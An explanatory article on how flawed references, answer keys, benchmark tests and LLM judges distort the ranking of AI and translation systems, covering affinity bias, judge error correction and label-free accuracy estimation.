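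How human references rank also depends on the rating method. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) used the mark-and-score method and found human references in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. In another method, MQM, raters classify each error, and the score is computed from the errors alone. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined MQM ratings for three of the 2024 language pairs and found that the reference came first in none of them. Two German references that were in the top group under the first method ranked sixth and ninth out of 19 under MQM. Across nine sets of MQM ratings from 2022 to 2024, the share of reference passages with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87%.

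Even the supplier of a reference translation may not know how good it is. When an automatic check gave WMT's 2024 Hindi reference a poor score, the company that translated it replied that its work was flawless. Human raters later placed the reference in the third group of systems.

Improving a translation can also move it further from the reference. In a 2025 WMT task, systems tried to correct machine translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that automatic correction could raise quality but often took the text further from the human reference.

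It is harder to measure how much a faulty reference lowers a good translation's score. Kim, Park and Kim took 288 passages that each had two German references, at least one of them with no marked errors. They scored that error-free reference against the other one with chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. The average score was 59.9 when the other reference was also free of errors and 52.2 when it was not. However, a quality model that was not given the other reference also produced lower scores for the passages where that reference had errors. Those passages may have been harder to translate, so the faulty references may not explain the drop.

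### Computer code

Text overlap is a poor guide to whether a program works. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and the reference solution tests whether a > b. A program with < in place of > differs by one character and returns the smaller number. A program that calls the language's built-in maximum function shares almost no text with the reference and works every time. In 2021, OpenAI researchers introduced HumanEval, a benchmark that runs programs against tests, and found that the BLEU scores of working and broken programs overlapped too much to separate the two.

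Running a program against tests checks what it does, regardless of how its code is written. But the people who write the tests usually work from one solution, and details of that solution can end up in the tests.

This happened in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The model can't see the tests, which come from the project's own repair. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that everything else still works. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

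OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one specific implementation. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. The audit left out problems that o3 solved consistently, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

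One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The original repair added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the problem description doesn't include that name. A model can repair the fault completely and still fail the tests because it gave its function a different name, just as a good translation can get a low BLEU score because its wording differs from the reference.

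Models that had seen the original repair had an advantage. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the project in question. Two models that repair faults equally well can therefore get different scores because one has memorized more of the original solution.

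If a model repaired every fault as described but could not guess the missing details in those 82 problems, it would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's announcement. Near 84%, a higher score may come from remembering the reference answers better rather than programming better.

### Answer keys with errors

An answer key is also a reference, and its errors have the same effect. Suppose a key is wrong on 3% of questions. System X is right on 99% of questions, including all those with a wrong key, so it loses three points on those questions and scores 96%. System Y is right on 97% and gives the key's wrong answer on the other 3%, so it scores 100%, four points higher than X despite being less accurate.

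*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated how common such errors are in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items for which a trained model's predictions cast doubt on the given label. Crowd workers then checked flagged items, five workers to an item, and an item counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted the label. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

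The rate of label errors in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, was first estimated at about 6%. Experts then reviewed a sample that included images an error-detection algorithm had not flagged, and their findings put the rate closer to 20%. In more than half of the errors they found among the unflagged images, two labels fitted but only one was given, so a system could lose marks for answering with the other.

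Correcting the labels had little effect on the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. That is unsurprising, because the corrections covered only about 3% of the images, too few to reverse a lead of more than six points.

On the images with corrected labels, the ranking of the 34 models depended heavily on which labels Northcutt and colleagues used. NASNet, a large model, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The original labels on these images were wrong, so a model that matched one had repeated the labellers' mistake. NASNet did this more often than ResNet-18.

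Some of the reversal is unavoidable, because a model that gives the wrong original label can't also give the right one. The choice of images may have added to it. The algorithm flagged images using the predictions of another model, ResNet-50, and the corrected label was always one those predictions had suggested. This probably helped ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and may have helped ResNet-18, which has a similar design.

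Northcutt and colleagues offer two other explanations. Large models may be better at learning the systematic mistakes that labellers make, and years of choosing designs by their scores on the original labels may have favoured models that reproduce those mistakes. Either way, the mistakes would matter more on a test with more mislabelled images. When these made up about 9% of the test instead of 3%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

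### Making better use of references

References remain popular because, once they are written, scoring another system takes little time or money, and laboratories that score the same output in the same way get the same number. Human ratings are slower and less consistent. At WMT in 2025, the correlation between different raters' scores for the same translations ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across language pairs.

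References also work well enough for scoring systems that are clearly worse than the reference translation. In human ratings of English to Icelandic translation, all 18 systems scored below the human translation, with scores from 10.5 to 77.6. Most of their differences from a good reference are likely to be errors, so counting differences should rank the systems roughly correctly.

An experiment by Kim, Park and Kim supports this. They damaged the references for nine translation systems in seven ways, then checked whether five automatic measures still ranked the systems in the same order. With five kinds of damage, including scrambled letters and added sentences, at most two of the 36 pairs of systems changed places. These errors were unrelated to any system's own mistakes, so they affected all nine systems in much the same way.

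The other two kinds of damage changed the order more. Putting the reference in the wrong language reversed up to four pairs under measures that use trained language models. Replacing the names of people and places reversed up to eight pairs under chrF. This second result is doubtful because chrF scores reportedly rose by 43 points on average, whereas changing names in a reference should normally reduce its overlap with a translation.

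Lavie and colleagues found further support for using references in 2025. Three fairly simple measures that use a reference, including chrF, were better than more elaborate trained measures at judging different translations of the same passage. They call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. Large language models acting as raters were best at picking the better system overall, which matters more for a ranking.

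One remedy for the weaknesses of references is to use several and give a system credit for matching any of them. Fewer valid alternatives and corrections then go unrewarded. In the example with the degraded copy, adding a second reference that is also right on 80% of questions, but with unrelated errors, would raise the perfect system's score from 80% to 96%. The copy would score 95.3% and fall to second place. The independent system would rise to 88% but still rank below the copy, because the copy would still get credit for the mistakes it shares with the first reference.

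Good references are expensive, and some tests now use machine translations instead. WMT (2026) announced that any references for its 2026 evaluation task would be machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. Such a reference may favour the system that produced the original translation, because that system is likely to make the same mistakes that remain in the reference.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes building such references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. Seven models produced candidate translations, and software chose one for each document. An early version chose text in the wrong language for 145 of 3,277 documents, often Russian instead of Kazakh, so the team added a language check. Human raters later found that the references were as good as the strongest competing systems' translations where the software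 had chosen a leading model's translation. Elsewhere, the references scored up to 17 points lower on the 100-point scale.

Checks that aren't tied to one solution avoid penalizing valid alternatives. OpenAI recommends that tests of code verify everything the task requires, ignore unimportant implementation details, and be hard to pass with shortcuts. Translations can't be tested by running them, so people still have to judge them. In earlier years WMT used automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate, but for 2026 it planned to have people rate every system, except perhaps obvious outliers (WMT, 2026).

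Where neither option is practical, people can check a sample of the existing marks. They need to sample both the answers that match the reference and the answers that don't:

accuracy = agreement × share of matches that are right + (1 − agreement) × share of mismatches that are right

In the earlier example, people checking the degraded copy would find that about 80% of its matches were right and none of its mismatches were. That gives an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0, or 76%. For the independent system, 99% of the matches and 66% of the mismatches would be right, which gives 90%. Checking only the mismatches would take less work and would find every case where a system corrects the reference, but it would miss the mistakes the copy shares with the reference, which make up 19% of the test.

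## Ranking models with a judge model

Human experts can mark only a limited number of answers, so developers and leaderboards often use a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Sometimes the judge answers the test questions itself, and other models are scored by how closely their answers match this reference. More often, it reads each model's answer and gives a verdict, such as whether the answer is right or which of two answers is better. Models that resemble the judge tend to score higher under this second method too, although it looks more like an independent check.

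### When the judge's answers are the key

Kim and colleagues tested the first method on the HELM data. They took the most accurate model from each company as a judge, scored the other models against its answers, and compared those scores with the models' true accuracy. The scores tended to be too high for models less accurate than the judge, with some of the largest errors for models from the judge's own company. They were too low for models more accurate than the judge.

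As with any reference, the error in each score equals shared mistakes minus corrections. A weaker model shares many of the judge's mistakes and corrects few, while a stronger model shares fewer and corrects more. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, weaker models are right only on questions the judge gets right, and stronger models are right on all of those and some others. Suppose also that when a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, which is the average for pairs of models on HELM.

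| True accuracy | Shared mistakes | Corrections | Score from the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 12% | 0% | 72% |
| 70% | 12% | 0% | 82% |
| 80% | 12% | 0% | 92% |
| 90% | 6% | 10% | 86% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The scores rank models correctly up to the judge's accuracy and in reverse order above it. The perfect model scores lower than the model with 70% accuracy. If that weaker model were related to the judge and repeated 90% of the judge's mistakes, it would also score higher than the model with 90% accuracy, with a score of 88%.

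On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the reversal among stronger models is as steep as it can be, and each extra point of accuracy lowers the score by a point. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge of this kind completely reverses the order of any set of models that are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that condition exactly, but the paper cites earlier work on classifiers in which the better of two was usually right on nearly everything the worse one got right. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to score the ten best models on that test. The resulting order was far from the true one, though not a full reversal.

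### Free verdicts and affinity bias

A judge that reads the answers could in principle recognize a correct answer it would not have produced itself. Leaderboards that use such judges often leave the judge out of the ranking, because language models are known to favour their own answers. Goel and colleagues tested whether excluding the judge is enough, or whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. They call this preference affinity bias, a term from research on job interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves.

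The experiment used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that also make sense without answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models, with similarity measured by CAPA, the chance-corrected measure described earlier. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. A model's score from a judge was the share of its free-text answers that the judge marked right.

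Judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%. The two models' multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%, so the judge ranked the weaker model higher.

A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key has to work out the answer itself. If it makes the same mistake as the model, the wrong answer looks right. Its verdict would then be partly a comparison with its own answer, though a good argument can still change that answer.

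The 0.84 overstates the bias, because accurate models tend to be more similar to capable judges and also deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations. This means predicting both the scores and the similarities from accuracy with a straight line, then correlating what the predictions leave unexplained. The formula is:

partial correlation = (r_vs − r_va × r_sa) / √((1 − r_va²)(1 − r_sa²))

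Here r is an ordinary correlation, and v, s and a stand for verdict score, similarity and accuracy. If r_vs were 0.84, r_va 0.85 and r_sa 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.16 / 0.316, or about 0.51. The actual partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for three of the smaller judges. Squaring them shows that similarity accounts for about 12% to 42% of the variation in verdict scores that accuracy does not explain.

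Higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions therefore does not fully explain why judges give similar models higher scores. But the judges marked free-text answers, and a model can be better at one format than the other. If models similar to a judge wrote better free-text answers than their multiple-choice accuracy predicts, that real difference in quality would look like bias in the partial correlation. Goel and colleagues also say that they have not established causation. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do this. The partial correlation also does not measure how many places a model would gain in a ranking from being similar to the judge.

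### Giving the same answers to different judges

Bias is easier to separate from quality when several judges mark the same answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from the same four families. Every judge judged every pair of answers in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge marked its own answers.

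The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others is a poor measure of family bias, because it also depends on how good the family's answers are. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers in 62.0% of comparisons and each other family's in 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge preferred Yi's answers in 49.7% and the others' in 50.1%, so it looks unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's the weakest. Across the families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality, as estimated from all the judges' verdicts.

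Awuni and colleagues instead compared how often different judges preferred the same family's answers. The other three judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.4% of comparisons and Yi's in 42.1%. The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased, since each preferred its own family's answers 7.6 percentage points more often than the other judges did. The difference was 3.4 points for the Llama judge and 8.4 for the Gemma judge.

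People also compared 400 of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. On the pairs where two annotators agreed, adding their preference to a statistical model of the verdicts did not reduce the family effect. This makes it less likely that the effect came from real differences in quality that only judges from the same family detected. However, the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

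Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. The judges assigned about twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to answers from their own family as to other answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect shrank by 61%. They describe this pattern but do not claim it proves the cause. Similarity in meaning and general style, measured with embeddings, did not predict the verdicts, so the result again depends on which kind of similarity one measures.

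Such a bias is more likely to change a ranking when the models' scores are close. In a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a judge model, the median gap between neighbouring models was 1.09 points, and the average lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. That average includes answers the judges had written themselves, so it doesn't isolate favouritism towards related models.

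In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, after adjustment for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. But this bias hardly mattered for the ranking, as the adjusted results were still in line with the original order of the models.

### Why agreement and consistency don't make a judge valid

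People usually defend a judge model by showing that it agrees with human raters or that it gives the same verdict when asked again. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined both defences using about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges made by nine companies.

Consistency is the weaker defence of a judge model, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent and useless. Of the judges tested, Qwen 3 8B came closest to this. Its verdicts on repeated runs had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but one of the two positions won about 69% of the time even though each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller position bias. Other judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had almost no position bias. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs,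 more than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

Agreement with people is better evidence, but its value depends on what the people were asked. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers experts preferred, while JudgeBench uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B matched the human preference 84% of the time on MT-Bench and ranked fifth among the 21 judges on chance-corrected agreement. On JudgeBench it matched the correct label 66% of the time and ranked 20th. A judge can therefore match people's preferences well and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

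Raw agreement also makes judges look better than chance-corrected agreement does. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, while Cohen's kappa, calculated here from the verdicts, was between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because with a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people rated as ties, and the judges' difficulty with ties probably accounts for much of the rest.

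The best judges did much better on objective questions. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96% of the JudgeBench labels, with a kappa of 0.875. Norman and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2026 and turned off built-in reasoning to make the models comparable, so current judges may well do better.

A judge that is usually right can still rank models wrongly, because its errors may favour some models over others. Suppose model A answers 75% of questions correctly and model B 85%, and the judge grades 90% of each model's answers correctly. If its only errors are accepting wrong answers from A and rejecting right answers from B, A scores 85% and B scores 75%, which reverses their order. Affinity bias makes such errors more likely if A makes the same mistakes as the judge and B answers those questions correctly.

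Dorner and colleagues show that a judge model, like a flawed reference, is certain to rank two models correctly only if one leads by more than twice the judge's error rate. At the 85% agreement reported between GPT-4 and experts on MT-Bench, that threshold is 30 points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, so ranking them with certainty would require agreement above 99%. These are worst cases, but the agreement figure alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour some models.

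### How many human labels a judge can save

The usual remedy is to have people mark a small random sample of answers and use their marks to correct the judge's result. In prediction-powered inference, the judge marks both this sample and a larger set, and the difference between the judge's and people's results on the sample is used to correct the judge's result on the larger set. For example, a judge might approve 82% of 10,000 answers. On 200 others, it approves 84% and people approve 78%. The judge is six points too generous on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 76%.

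This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. Its precision depends mostly on the small set, because that is where the correction comes from. Dorner and colleagues worked out how much a judge can help at best. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks, then adding any number of judge verdicts is worth at most multiplying the human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

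They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers are, so the multiplier is at most 2. If an evaluation needs 1,000 human labels, such a judge can't reduce that number below 500, even with millions of verdicts.

This is because a good model makes few mistakes, and a worse judge makes at least as many. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are correct on 90% of its answers. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, but it also rejects right answers to a tenth of the test's questions, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8, so about 556 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 1,000 human labels alone. If the judge's errors are split evenly between false alarms and missed mistakes, ρ² falls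 to 0.20, and the same precision takes about 800 human labels.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving slightly, but it was still below a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

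The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it may be for a puzzle whose solution is easy to check. If the judge makes only a quarter as many errors as the model, the multiplier can be as high as 8. Judges can also save more human marking when they are clearly stronger than the models they mark. They help least with a new model that may be better than every available judge, and human marking is also hardest to get for such a model.

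### Correcting for a judge's error rates

A second kind of correction describes the judge's errors explicitly. Let T be the share of bad answers that the judge flags as bad, and F the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. Then:

share flagged = F + (T − F) × true failure rate

If a judge flags 90% of failed answers (T) and 10% of acceptable ones (F), and it flags 26% of a model's answers overall, the model's true failure rate is (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 20%.

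The two rates may not be the same for every model. Suppose another model also fails on 20% of questions but makes mistakes that the judge tends to share, so the judge catches only 70% of its bad answers. The judge flags 22% of the answers, and the formula with the original rates gives a failure rate of 15%, so part of the affinity bias remains after the correction. Kim and colleagues therefore advise calibrating every pair of judge and model on correct labels, which requires new labels for each model in the ranking.

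*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 25% and the rates above, the judge would flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. The test lowers this 30% threshold to allow for chance, including the uncertainty in T and F. Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and people mark 100, of which 25 are bad. To keep the risk of passing an unsafe model near 5%, the test passes a model only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 19%. Almost all of this margin comes from having only 100 human labels, so more judge verdicts would barely reduce it.

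A poor judge can make this test worse than using the 100 human labels alone, and Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which this happens. If the model's true failure rate is 20% and the limit is 25%, a judge with a T of 90% and an F of 10% is only slightly better than no judge, and one with a T of 80% and the same F is worse than no judge. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually detected good models more often than this test did. However, estimating T and F shows what kind of errors a judge makes, which helps in choosing one.

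*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate, T and F together, and keeps T and F within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This can introduce a small bias, but it stops the estimates from varying widely when there are few labels. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that separated answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. For an unbiased estimate, about 1.4 times as many labels would give the same 30% reduction, so the gain is useful but within the range expected from Dorner and colleagues' limit.

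### When a bias can be identified

All of these corrections need some trusted labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons between answers can't show how much a feature that judges are known to favour, such as length, affects the scores. Those comparisons are therefore not enough to subtract the feature's effect and do without the labels.

In the standard model of such comparisons, the judge's preference depends on the difference in apparent quality:

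apparent quality = true quality + c × length

Here c is the strength of the length bias. Suppose a long answer consistently beats a short one. The long answer may be better, with c equal to zero, or the two may be equally good and the judge may be biased toward length. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. The same holds for any number of answers, because lowering c by any amount and raising each answer's true quality by that amount times its length changes none of the predictions. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

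Any score "debiased" for length depends on an assumption about how length and quality are related. The usual method assumes they are unrelated, so it treats any part of apparent quality that correlates with length as bias. If longer answers really are better, the method removes real quality from the score.

Correcting for a supposed bias made the rankings worse on two of the datasets that Xu and colleagues tried. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, longer summaries tended to get higher human scores. The original ranking found 52% of the best summaries, and removing the supposed length bias reduced this to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%. Correction worked well on LLMBar, which includes pairs where the worse answer was designed to look attractive. On one group of these pairs, agreement with the correct preference rose from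 58% to 86%, although Xu and colleagues had used correct labels to fit that correction.

In their own test sets, which were designed so that length was unrelated to quality, correction helped five inexpensive judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. It made little or no difference for the leading models, most of which already found all the best answers.

Even length bias is hard to check for, because a judge can favour wording that seems substantial without favouring length itself. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini. But when Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it chose the one with authoritative-sounding elaboration every time, and it marked down answers padded with obvious filler.

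Collecting different data solves this problem. Writing the same content in a short and a long form holds quality constant, so any preference between the two must come from the judge. With this design, Xu and colleagues could estimate c from the verdicts. Position bias can be measured in a similar way, by swapping the order of two answers without changing them. Where rewriting isn't possible, a few trusted comparisons can show whether a correction helps. With at least ten of these, Xu and colleagues' check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each sample size. But even with 40, it approved only 59% of the corrections it should have.

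Telling a judge to ignore a feature can also make it miss real differences in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied answers with source labels and citation marks. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed that preference, but they also made judges call a tie when one answer was better. In 100 further pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion but one left out a step in the evidence, and two human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91. GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer almost every time under ordinary instructions and only 2% of the time under the strictest ones, which were meant as a stress test. Milder instructions had a smaller effect, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still fell to 71.5%. Removing the citations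 before comparing the content brought all the judges back above 96%, at more than five times the cost.

Xu and colleagues' proof also applies to affinity bias, if one replaces length with whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. When a single judge prefers answers from its own family, its comparisons can't show whether the judge is biased or those answers are better. A panel of judges from several families, like the one Awuni and colleagues used, can show that one judge prefers its own family's answers more than the other judges do. But it can't detect a preference that all its judges share, and models from different companies share many mistakes. Detecting those mistakes requires labels from a source that doesn't share them.

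## Estimating accuracy from agreement when there is no answer key

Agreement between systems can show how accurate they are without any labels, but only if there are at least three systems, they make mistakes independently, and they do better than guessing. The argument is simplest for questions with two options, because two systems then give the same answer exactly when both are right or both are wrong.

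### Three systems with unrelated errors

As before, two systems with accuracies a and b and unrelated errors have an expected match of c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2c − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Each factor on the right is 0 for a system that guesses and 1 for a perfect system. Two systems give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to determine their accuracies. For example, an agreement of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, and also 1 and 0.74. A third system adds one unknown and two equations, giving three equations with three unknowns.

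Suppose systems P, Q and R are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of questions. Someone without an answer key sees only that P and Q agree on 74% of questions, P and R on 66%, and Q and R on 62%. If c is a pair's agreement rate, the values of 2c − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve P and dividing by the third gives the square of P's factor, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. P's factor is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for Q and 0.7 for R.

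The square root could also be −0.8. Systems with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other exactly as often as P, Q and R do, so the method has to assume that the systems beat chance.

Even when its assumptions hold, the method needs more questions than scoring with an answer key does. Dividing P's factor by Q's shows that the method ranks P above Q exactly when P agrees with R more often than Q does. The ranking therefore depends on the four-point gap between their rates of agreement with R, 66% and 62%, whereas an answer key would show a ten-point gap in accuracy. It takes about 650 questions for the four-point gap to be twice its standard error, and about 100 for the ten-point gap.

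### When two of the systems share mistakes

Now suppose Q and R are wrong together on 10% of questions instead of the 6% expected by chance. Their accuracies and their agreement with P stay the same, but they agree with each other on 70% of questions instead of 62%.

| System | True accuracy | Estimate with unrelated errors | Estimate when Q and R share mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 90% | 90% | 81% |
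| Q | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| R | 70% | 70% | 76% |

The method now ranks Q first. In effect, it uses R as a reference for comparing P and Q, which favors Q because Q shares R's mistakes. The error correlation between Q and R is about 0.22, well below the average of 0.38 that Chen found between language models on MMLU-Pro. The order of P and Q changes once Q and R are both wrong on more than 8% of questions.

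Some kinds of shared error leave the ranking of systems unchanged. In the earlier example of a test with an easy half and a hard half, unrelated systems with 80% accuracy agreed on 76% of questions. Three such systems would each get an estimate of 86%. If their accuracies differed, the estimates would still rank them correctly as long as each system also beat chance on the hard half. But the agreements among three systems don't show whether their errors are unrelated, related to the same degree or related mainly in one pair, so ranking systems from agreement requires an assumption about their errors that comes from another source.

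### Dawid and Skene's method

The classic method of this kind was designed to assess human observers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make errors when nobody knows the patient's true response.

Their method can start from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's answer to each question. It estimates each observer's error rates as if the current guesses were right, then works out the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. The method estimates a separate error rate for each observer and each combination of true and reported answer, so it can allow for an observer's habit of choosing one particular wrong answer.

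*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends the three-system calculation to any number of classifiers that choose between two options. If errors are independent, the covariance between any two classifiers' predictions is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, much as 2c − 1 is above. With four or more classifiers, there are more equations than unknowns, so some violations of independence become detectable.

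Passing that check does not prove that the estimates measure accuracy. Suppose several systems learned from the same source, which is right on 80% of two-option questions. Each gives the source's answer on 95% of questions and the other answer on a random 5%. Another system differs from the source on 15% of questions, always correcting a mistake. Its accuracy is 95%, while the others' is 77%. All the equations hold exactly, but the hidden answer they recover is the source's, not the correct one. The method therefore estimates the most accurate system's accuracy at 85% and the others' at 95%.

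Researchers now use Dawid and Skene's method to combine the verdicts of several judge models. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to yes-or-no verdicts and, like other such work, has to decide which of two hidden classes means "right". It chooses the class that agrees better with the majority of judges, which is a practical way of assuming that the judges beat chance. *AGORA* (2026) points out that the method sorts answers into a fixed number of classes, so it is the wrong model if quality varies continuously.

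In practice, shared mistakes make the method overestimate accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate the error rates of language models that judged whether claims were true. Two models can't share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes, so their rate of shared mistakes should be no higher than the lower of their two estimated error rates. On claims about the sentiment of film reviews, the measured rate of shared mistakes was higher than that for 51 of 78 pairs. The method had counted agreement on false claims as evidence that the claims were true.

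It also did little to improve the verdicts of a panel of nine judge models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Combining their verdicts in this way gave accuracies from 70.7% to 92.7% on four datasets, about the same as a simple majority vote. The best single judge was more accurate on all four. Nine judges with independent errors would have reached 91.7% to 99.5%.

### Adding other information

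Some methods use a second group of cases instead of a third system. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) builds on the Hui–Walter method from epidemiology, which combines results from several populations. Two medical tests have four possible combinations of results, whose frequencies add up to one, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, which is enough to find two error rates for each test and the disease rate in each population. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, the tests must have the same error rates in both, and their errors must still be independent.

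*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical rules as well as agreement between classifiers to estimate their accuracy. If the classifiers' answers break a rule such as "nothing can belong to both of these categories", at least one answer must be wrong. On four datasets, the estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

Gorbett and colleagues used contradictions to find a guaranteed minimum of shared error. They gave two models both a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake whichever claim is true, so no labels are needed. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model accepted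 the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer when there are no labels. They proved that no other statistic from the same unlabelled verdicts can raise the guaranteed minimum without an assumption about which claims are true.

### Agreement on the line

Researchers also use agreement to estimate accuracy on a dataset that has no answer key when they have a key for a different dataset. This is useful because image classifiers usually do worse on pictures unlike those they trained on, such as pictures with added fog, and new pictures are cheaper to collect than to label.

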